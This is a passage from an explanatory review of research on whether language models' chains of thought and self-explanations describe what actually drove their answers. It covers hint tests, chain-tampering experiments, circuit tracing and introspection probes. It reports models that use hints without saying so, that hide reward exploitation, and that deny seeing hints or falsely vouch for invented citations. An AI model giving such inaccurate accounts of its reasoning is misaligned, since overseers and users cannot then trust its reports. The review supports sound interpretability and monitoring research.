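*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and memory. A shopper might know that she hesitated between two pairs of stockings and then settled on one, without knowing what made her choose it. This may well answer the objection from the stocking experiment, but someone who wants to contest a decision usually needs to know what caused it.

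A model writes a chain of thought while it works on a problem, like a person thinking aloud. The chatbot made its remark about the yellow line afterwards, as people did in the stocking interview. Although explaining during the work is better timing, a chain of thought may still not mention everything that influenced the model. Researchers have tested this by adding hints to the model's questions.

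## Language models that follow a hint and give another reason

People often put a few solved questions before the real one to show a language model the format. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in the solved questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the new question, and their accuracy fell. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for choosing A and did not mention the pattern.

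Position influenced these models' answers much as it had influenced the shoppers' choice of stockings. But Turpin and colleagues could ask the same model the same question with and without the pattern, so they could tell which answers the pattern had changed.

Their models were ordinary language models that wrote out some reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Reasoning models might do better, since developers train them to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using exam questions with hints added. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

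### How the test counts a hint

Young repeated the experiment on other models with the same six types of hint. One is a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is, say, C. Another is a statement that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation. Three more present C as the answer in the question's data tags, the answer an automatic grader marks as correct, or the answer in a key obtained without permission. The sixth moves the suggested answer to position A without adding any words. In Young's version, the suggested answer is always wrong.

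The tester asks each question once without a hint and once with one. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, the tester counts the hint as used and (in practice with another language model) checks the chain of thought for an acknowledgment of it. The tester excludes questions on which the answer stays the same.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 four-option questions and switches to the hinted answer on 24 of them. Its chain of thought mentions the hint in 6 of those 24 cases, so the rate of mention is 25%.

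But models also change their answers at random. Suppose 6 other answers moved to the two options that nobody had suggested, an average of 3 each. Then about 3 of the 24 switches to the suggested answer would probably have happened without the hint. Removing them leaves 21, and the rate rises to 6 out of 21, or 29%. If 24 answers had moved to the unsuggested options, an average of 12 each, half of the switches to the suggested answer would be due to chance and the rate would be 50%. Skipping this correction can make a model that often changes its answers at random look much less faithful than it is.

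The rate also isn't the share of all the model's explanations that are faithful. In the example, only 18 of the 100 answers switched to match a hint that the chain of thought left out. The test doesn't show whether the explanations for the other answers were good.

Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded right answers made the models mention hints modestly more often, but the gains then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since rewarding the answer doesn't encourage a model to mention where the answer came from.

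These rates are low, but Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models still mention such cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives.

### Results for newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The five written hints led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, which Young counts among the leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026, had rates of 68.3% and 73.1%. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than small ones.

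These figures look much healthier than those from 2025, but part of the difference comes from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were blunter and so easier to remark on, that the new judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed in the meantime. (Young's rule also treats every switch to the suggested answer as the hint's doing, with no correction for chance.)

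How often models appear to disclose a hint depends heavily on how their chains of thought are judged. Young used two methods on the same chains. One mostly searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed any chain that contained one. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the chain *depended* on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the phrase search passed 97.3% of the chains and Claude passed 53.9%. Many chains apparently mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. A reader of such a chain learns that the professor gave an opinion, but not how much it influenced the answer.

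How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. By Claude's count, they acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged the claim that they had previously given the same answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds for other models, tests that suggest only wrong answers overstate how often models acknowledge hints.

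These rates are for the chain of thought, which users may never open. Young ran a rough keyword search on the chains and the final replies separately, and found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A milder reading is that replies leave out most of the preceding reasoning because their purpose is to answer the question. Either way, users who read only the reply usually get a reason that doesn't mention the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions worse cases from earlier research, in which models stated that they saw no hints in the question while using them.

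### Carrying a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that researchers have concluded too much from these results. A model's computation is spread over many numbers at once, and any account of it in sentences has to leave most of it out. A chain that omits the professor may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the steps it does contain may have led to the answer.

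They first repeated the hint test on three small models, with three sets of questions and three hints: the professor, the data tags, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought for switched answers did not mention the hint. They then scored these supposedly unfaithful chains by two other measures.

The Filler Tokens measure replaces the whole chain with three dots and leaves the hint in place. If the answer changes, the chain was contributing something, so it counts as faithful. More than 20% of the chains passed in many of the combinations, and 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. In a follow-up with two larger models, up to 72% passed.

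The other measure, Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning steps, alters the model instead of the text. The researchers adjust the model's parameters until it has unlearned one step of the chain, then ask the question again without any chain. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the content of that step. A chain passes if it has at least one such step. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed in every combination. The measure only covers cases where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, because otherwise there is nothing to compare.

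The two measures often disagreed. Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, did well on Filler Tokens and badly on unlearning, while Llama-3.2-3B did the reverse. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness. That seems right, but it also weakens the claim, for any model, that more than half of the chains are faithful after all.

Their best evidence comes from swapping chains between questions. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability it gives to the suggested answer. The hint can work in two ways, and each has its own average:

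$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is the change in the suggested answer's probability when the model sees the hint but reads the chain it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the model reads the chain it wrote with the hint but doesn't see the hint itself. Suppose the suggested answer normally has a probability of 10%, adding only the hint raises it to 30%, and swapping in only the chain raises it to 40%. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

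With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger in most cases with the data tags, which give the answer away, while the indirect effect was larger in most cases with the black squares.

So a chain that never mentions the professor can push a model that was not shown the hint towards the professor's answer. This is good evidence against the idea that such chains are added after the model has settled on an answer and have no effect on it. But the chain gives reasons for an option that the model would not have chosen without the hint, and it leaves out the hint. If an explanation of why the model answered as it did should name what made the difference, this one fails, since the tester selected these cases because the hint changed the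 answer. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they accept the hint test as a measure of what models report.

They also asked whether a model would mention the hint given more attempts. They drew 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For example, if 2 out of 10 chains mention it, the chance that a random 3 of the 10 include at least one of those 2 is 53%. For Gemma and the professor hint, the chance came close to 90% with 16 chains. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and more attempts hardly helped with the data tags or the black squares.

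Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steady rise for the professor hint as a sign that the models' reports are incomplete. But this number can never fall as $k$ grows, and it rises whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint, for any reason. Even if a different chain would have mentioned the professor, that doesn't help a user who reads only one.

Their judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They therefore repeated the two alternative measures on chains that contained no hint words, and the findings held.

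### Cutting and altering the chain

The Filler Tokens test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's chain of thought but kept the question the same. They reasoned that if a model gives the same answer however its chain is changed, the chain probably didn't produce the answer.

In one of their questions, 30% of Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. The written steps clearly affected its answer here. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the chain and let the model continue, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

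How much a model's chain of thought affected its answer depended on the type of question. Lanham and colleagues compared the answers a model gave with its full chain of thought and with none. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The smaller effect on science questions makes sense, because the model already got between 82% and 96% of those right without the chain. On a set of logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved the score.

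Larger models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers it acquires in training) changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning in more capable models. A better description might be that the larger models needed the chain less, and what they wrote could still have been accurate. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to observe the process inside the model.

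Two of their other tests suggest that the model does use the reasoning written in the chain. Replacing the chain with dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no chain, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computing time. Accuracy also barely changed when another model reworded the chain, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the choice of words.

These were 2023 models whose chains of thought were about four sentences long. A reasoning model may write for pages. When He and colleagues erased such chains, they found that a model can depend on them almost completely for hard mathematics. Later researchers have also shown that the results of such tampering are easy to misread.

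If a model's answer stays the same after researchers put a mistake in its chain of thought, for instance, the model may have ignored the chain, but it may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer even when the researchers delete the question and leave only the corrupted chain. This was especially common in larger models. As a precaution, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts off everything after the mistake, which leaves the model no later steps in which to correct it.

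But if the answer changes, the model may have just copied it from the chain. Many chains end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is choice (D)". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain relies mainly on this sentence and less on the steps before it. If so, altering the last sentence will make the chain look important, and altering an earlier step will make it look useless, even if the model used those steps while writing the chain.

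*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a chain of thought where the answer becomes fixed. If the researchers cut the chain there, the model gives the same answer as it would after the whole chain. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, corrupting the text before this point did far more damage than corrupting the text after it. The later text often includes passages in which the model appears to doubt or recheck its answer. A reader would probably find these passages the most reassuring part of the chain, but they had little or no effect.

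### Steps that have nothing to do with the problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and tested whether the steps need to make sense at all. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. They chose mazes because a program can check every step, which nobody can do for pages of loose English.

The training examples included a record of a search by A\*, a standard search method. A\* repeatedly explores the square with the smallest sum of the distance already travelled and the estimated distance to the goal. The record lists each square when A\* considers it and again when A\* has finished with it. A model trained on these examples writes out a similar search before giving its path.

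Models trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes, while models also trained on the search records solved 79.9%. The researchers then trained new models on shuffled records, which paired each maze with the search from a different maze. These models solved 83.3%, although none of the searches they wrote before a correct path was valid.

Models trained on correct records solved none of the cave-like mazes, a type not seen in training, while models trained on shuffled records solved 11.7%. When the researchers used a different type of maze for training, models trained on correct records solved 62.1% of the cave-like mazes and models trained on shuffled records solved 95.4%.

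Reinforcement learning widened the gap between how often models reached correct answers and how often their steps were valid. In one case, a correctly trained model solved 40.8% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 63.7% after it, but the share of those solutions that came with a valid search fell from 89% to 52.1%.

It isn't clear why irrelevant records help. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than correctness, because mixing a few shuffled records into the correct ones made models perform worse, but shuffling all of them reversed the drop. Whatever the reason, a chain can improve a model's answers without describing how the model reached them.

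The chains of a large language model may still be meaningful. The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 symbols and no English, while a chatbot is trained on enormous amounts of text in which words such as "therefore" usually have their normal meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after further training of Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on English, but this only shows again that training can break the link between the steps and the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, where nobody had tried to break that link, changing 24% to 20% in the chain changed the answer.

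In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati and others from the same group object to calling this text "thoughts". They argue that the word leads people to assume that sensible steps cause correct answers and that longer chains mean harder problems. The maze results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. For the type of maze a model had trained on, the length of its written search closely followed the maze's difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.98), but for another type the two were essentially unrelated (0.02).

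### A whiteboard and no memory

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of the chain of thought differently, using a thought experiment. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. Before each reset, you can read the board and add one word.

You would probably write down intermediate results, since you'd lose everything else, but you wouldn't write down all the mental arithmetic behind them. You might also use abbreviations or private symbols that would make sense to you ten seconds later but not to a visitor. A language model is in a similar position, because only the growing text carries new information from one run to the next. Levy and colleagues call this text a *state*, meaning what a process must store to continue.

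They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get to 42. But few people would accept that list as an explanation of 42, because it contains the earlier results and not the method. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again at the end. The stored numbers would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took them for the actual sequence.

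MYCIN's history tree was a log of what the program had done, whereas a state only has to contain what the program will use next. A chain can therefore be necessary for an answer and still not mention the professor. Levy and colleagues also doubt that one text can both serve the machine well and explain its work well to a reader. The most efficient notes for a machine may be hard to read, and rewriting them as a tidy explanation may remove something the machine needs. Some researchers have models pass on lists of numbers instead of words.

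The whiteboard example shows only what could happen, so Levy and colleagues go too far in stating flatly that the text is not a faithful explanation. A model could in principle use words as a private code, but Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this when they reworded their 2023 model's chains of thought. As Levy and colleagues themselves suggest, this may be because a model trained on ordinary language can most easily use words in roughly their ordinary sense. The text can be incomplete but accurate, like the list of Catalan numbers.

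### When the answer is a movement

An observer can compare a self-driving car's stated reason with what the car does. Alpamayo-R1-10B, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, takes in video from a car's cameras and produces a short explanation in English and a path for the next few moments. Connected but separate parts of the model produce the explanation and the path, so the two may not match.

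Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran this model three times on each of 100 driving scenes. When the model wrote that the car would stop, its planned path kept the car moving in 37.9% of cases. When it wrote that the car would stay in its lane or move slightly to one side, the path always matched. The test for stopping is strict because the car has to be nearly stationary by the end of the path, so a car still braking would count as a failure.

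In 94 runs the text did not mention a nearby pedestrian. These omissions are less alarming than they sound, because "nearby" included people up to 30 metres behind the car, and a good explanation of why a car is slowing down doesn't have to list them.

Mayumu and colleagues also changed the input by blurring the front camera's pictures and covering a tenth of each. The path changed in 97.7% of the 265 usable runs. In 38 runs (14.3%), it changed while the explanation stayed word for word the same, so anyone who relied on the explanation would have missed the change. In another 83.4%, both changed. Mayumu and colleagues count these runs as faithful, which is generous because the model had already given different explanations in 88 of the 100 scenes when only the random number that starts each run changed.

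## Adding 36 and 59: what a model did and what it said it did

Adding a hint or blurring a picture can show that something mattered to a model's answer, but not how the model used it. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a small arithmetic problem. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

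Schools teach this method, and it gives 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation, they found that the model had added the numbers differently.

### How researchers trace a circuit

The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore studied a version of the network in which some parts are replaced by a more readable component trained to imitate them. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement component had 30 million features, most of them inactive at any given moment. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to sums that end in 5.

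For a particular question, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. They discard the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and draw the rest as a diagram. The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppress a feature in the real model or swap it for another, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts. The swap of Texas for California was one such test.

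### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated its size. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this fed into a feature for sums near 92. (The labels are rough names for ranges, so they don't have to add up exactly.)

The other path dealt only with the last digit. One of its features responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it activated a feature for sums that end in 5. Like many people, the model had memorised the addition table for single digits.

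Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do. The numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and of 85, 95 and 105, the closest to 92 is 95. If $s$ is the true sum and $r$ is the rough estimate, then the number with the right last digit that lies closest to $r$ will be $s$ whenever

$$|r - s| < 5.$$

The estimate is off by 3, which is close enough. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85. (This is a simplification, because the model's features make some answers more probable than others rather than applying a rule about the closest number.) A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so a wrong answer might not reveal which method produced it.

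The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tasks that few people would describe as arithmetic, such as completing a citation. In a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

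### Why the model described carrying

The model's account was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe has no step that carries a 1 to the tens column, and the account leaves out the rough estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues had first traced the sum as a bare calculation, "calc: 36+59=", so the model might have added differently when asked for it in a conversation. They also traced the model's answer of 95 in the conversation and found the same set of features.

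*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes the mismatch to the different ways the model learned to add and to describe addition. Training on sums such as "36+59=" favours any internal method that produces the right answer, whether or not a person would think of it. The model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain that they carry the 1, and nothing in training checks that description against the method the model uses.

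So the model's answer to "how did you get that?" accurately described how people add. Someone who had never seen the model could have given the same answer, just as Nisbett and Bellows' observers could predict the readers' reasons without seeing the job applicant's file.

### Limits of the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try. Their published examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The stand-in imitates the original imperfectly, so each diagram contains "error nodes" for the part that nobody can interpret. The stand-in also uses the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one position in the text to another, without explaining them. People choose how to label and group the parts of each diagram.

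A carrying step could therefore exist in the part the diagram misses. Such a step seems unlikely to make the model's account correct, because the two paths are enough to produce the answer and the *Polymer* experiment shows that changing one of them changes the result. But the tracing is stronger evidence that these paths exist than that no others do.

### The argument that a model cannot explain itself

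Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such a mismatch follows from how the models work, so it could be predicted without tracing. To explain an output, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, as it did to produce the output. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters or the internal activity that led to the output. If the model can't access this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it.

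Sarkar doesn't think it helps to ask for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the output they are supposed to explain.

The paper's main warning is the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to check the citations, it assured them that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. This shows how risky it is to rely on a model to confirm its own claims. It bears less on the argument in principle, because ChatGPT's false statement was about the databases, not its own workings.

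Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations. A chatbot could state that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer, which might prompt the user to think harder about it. Users often don't need to know how the model produced its answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, wants to know how the formula works.

The argument depends on the "if". Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat it but conclude only that self-explanations are *unlikely* to come from real introspection. Their caution is justified because when a transformer writes a later word, its attention mechanism can retrieve internal results from earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that a layer can retrieve any of these results that was computed in an earlier layer. Some of the results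 that led to "95" were therefore still available when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about carrying the 1.

This means that a self-explanation *could* draw on the earlier computation, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. The results are not a record like MYCIN's history tree, because nothing marks them as steps or indicates what they were for.

### Right for the wrong reason

Even a faithful explanation doesn't settle the question. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs. They asked it which one other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

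The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the question, but features for it were active in the model before it answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. So the explanation named something that had influenced the answer.

The model may still not have consulted its earlier state. It could have reread the symptoms and its own suggestion and worked out that they fit preeclampsia, as any doctor could. A correct report counts as introspection only if the internal state caused the report and the model did not infer it from outside evidence.

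One test for introspection is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, since the other model has only outside evidence. Binder and colleagues used this test in *Looking Inward* (2025) and concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. That would contradict the claim that they have no access to themselves. But a model could know what it will do without knowing why, just as a shopper might correctly predict that she'll pick the stockings on the right without knowing what draws her to them.

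A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. They calculated how a small change to the model's state, meaning its list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text, would change the list at the final layer, both at that position and at every later one. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

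$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying a list by $J_\ell$ gives its average effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step turns this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the list makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging leaves out effects specific to one text.

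Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens because such a table of derivatives is called a Jacobian. "J-space" is their name for the part of the state that a few of these words can capture. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

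They then adapted an earlier test of introspection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of its reply, saying that it had detected a thought, and let it fill in the word. With nothing implanted, the most likely word was "elephant". When they added the direction for "lightning" to the model's state while it read the question, it filled in "lightning". It named the implanted concept in most trials.

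This is much stronger evidence of access than a correct medical explanation, because lightning appeared nowhere in the text and the model couldn't have inferred it. The word came up only where the thought belonged in the reply, so the change didn't simply make the model say "lightning" everywhere.

Gurnee and colleagues also found some of the components that correct reports depend on. These are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that were best at passing on J-space content, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

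But the test measures whether a model can *name* an implanted thought, not whether it would notice one. The researchers had already written the claim that the model had detected a thought, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. "Elephant" shows what can happen when that claim is false, though the word wasn't arbitrary, since the lens had shown it while the model was reading the question. Johansson's participants were in a similar position when they held a photograph they hadn't chosen and had to say why they liked it.

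### What goes on outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. About 25 of its word directions were typically active at once. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any point, and earlier ones dropped out as new ones arrived.

This small part had a large influence on what the model reported. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its internal representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6 or 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

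Many other abilities don't need the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence they had inserted.

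A similar split appeared with line lengths. The model could continue a text and break the lines at about the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. When they replaced the forties with the sixties, it answered 65.

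So the model can use a piece of information without being ready to report it, and can make it reportable when someone asks. This complicates the standard view of after-the-fact explanations, because the question may bring into the J-space a fact that was not there when the model used it, and the answer can then be accurate.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at every position. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. It did much worse at translation and summaries, and under the heaviest suppression it got almost none of the questions with an unstated middle step right. It kept more of its ability at school mathematics when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that would otherwise have had to be in the J-space. Anthropic says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive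 functions", which is a sweeping description of a drop on some tasks.

Some arithmetic results do appear in the J-space. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. A model that could report these numbers would outline the calculation well, but it wouldn't be explaining how it added 4 and 17. In other tests, swaps of small numbers often failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with such numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of them may not match the lens's directions. The first possibility would fit the Haiku case, though the evidence comes from different models and tasks.

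The lens is biased by design toward single tokens. It can miss a concept that has no one-word name, and it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The finding that reportable states come in words is therefore partly a result of the method. The lens's output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete, but suggest that words may really have a special role in a system that can act only by writing them. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part.

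The term "workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience in which the brain makes a small selection of its activity available to many processes at once, including speech. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to the pair's questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experience. Most of the model's activity lies outside the part it mainly reports from, and this is what matters for judging its explanations.

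### A reset button that did nothing

Even when a report reflects an internal state, that state may not be a good guide to what the listener wants to know. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, for a new reason each time. With each action, the models had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

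The models could use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and returned them to a neutral state, but it only printed a message to that effect. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. In one case, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". Opus 4.5's ratings fell by an average of 1.48 points after the reset tool and not at all after a neutral tool that checked the system's status.

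The comparison with the neutral tool matters because the models chose when to use each tool. If they tended to press reset when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings might have fallen anyway. The difference between the tools was clear overall, but for GPT-5.1, which rarely reported much strain, it was small enough to be due to chance.

Szeider then varied the wording. The tool's description alone produced the whole effect, even when the tool's message was neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task. Given the same instruction, Opus 4.5 never used the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

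Perhaps nothing relevant changed inside the models and they wrote what fitted the story of a reset. Or perhaps the description did change their internal state and they reported the change correctly, as a patient may truly feel less pain after a sugar pill. Their state could have changed even though the task stayed the same throughout. Szeider points out that the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

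The paper's title is therefore a little too strong if "fail" means the reports were false. The experiment does show that developers shouldn't take a calmer rating as a sign of progress. The same problem could affect a statement such as "I'm confident in this answer", which Szeider suggests testing with a tool that is said to improve confidence but doesn't. To find out whether the reports were false, researchers would have to combine this kind of test with a look inside the model.

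### Checking stated concepts against internal ones

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, offer a method for comparing explanations with internal states on many questions. They ask a model a question, then ask it to explain its answer. A second model picks out the concepts that the explanation mentions. The researchers then check each concept against the internal activity that produced the answer, and score the explanation by the share that pass:

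$$F = \frac{\text{number of stated concepts found to matter inside}}{\text{number of stated concepts}}.$$

An explanation that names four concepts, three of which pass, scores 0.75.

When a model is asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, the middle step is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. If the model's explanation names Bergman, the researchers look for Bergman in its early layers, using a technique that gets the model to describe one of its internal states in words. Because there is only one concept to check, the score is 0 or 1. In one of their examples, a model answered correctly and cited the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation, but its internal state pointed to Noam Chomsky.

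They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. When the answer was right, the middle step in the explanation also turned up inside the model between 48% and 69% of the time. The rate rose with size among the Gemma models. When the answer was wrong, the range was 33% to 60%, so a wrong answer can still come with a faithful explanation. The questions were hard for these models, and the best got only 22% right.

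For these questions, the method checks only whether a concept is present, not whether the model uses it. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, "Spanish" was in the J-space while the model continued the Spanish passage, but swapping it made no difference. A concept might also be missing because the tool failed to detect it, or because the model went straight from *Persona* to Sweden without passing through Bergman. For classifying texts, Bhan and colleagues use a second version that changes the internal concept and measures the effect on the answer, which gives better evidence that the concept mattered.

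Neither version penalises an explanation for what it leaves out, because the score counts only the concepts the explanation states. If a model followed a professor's hint and then gave two other reasons that had also played some part, it would get full marks.

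## Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

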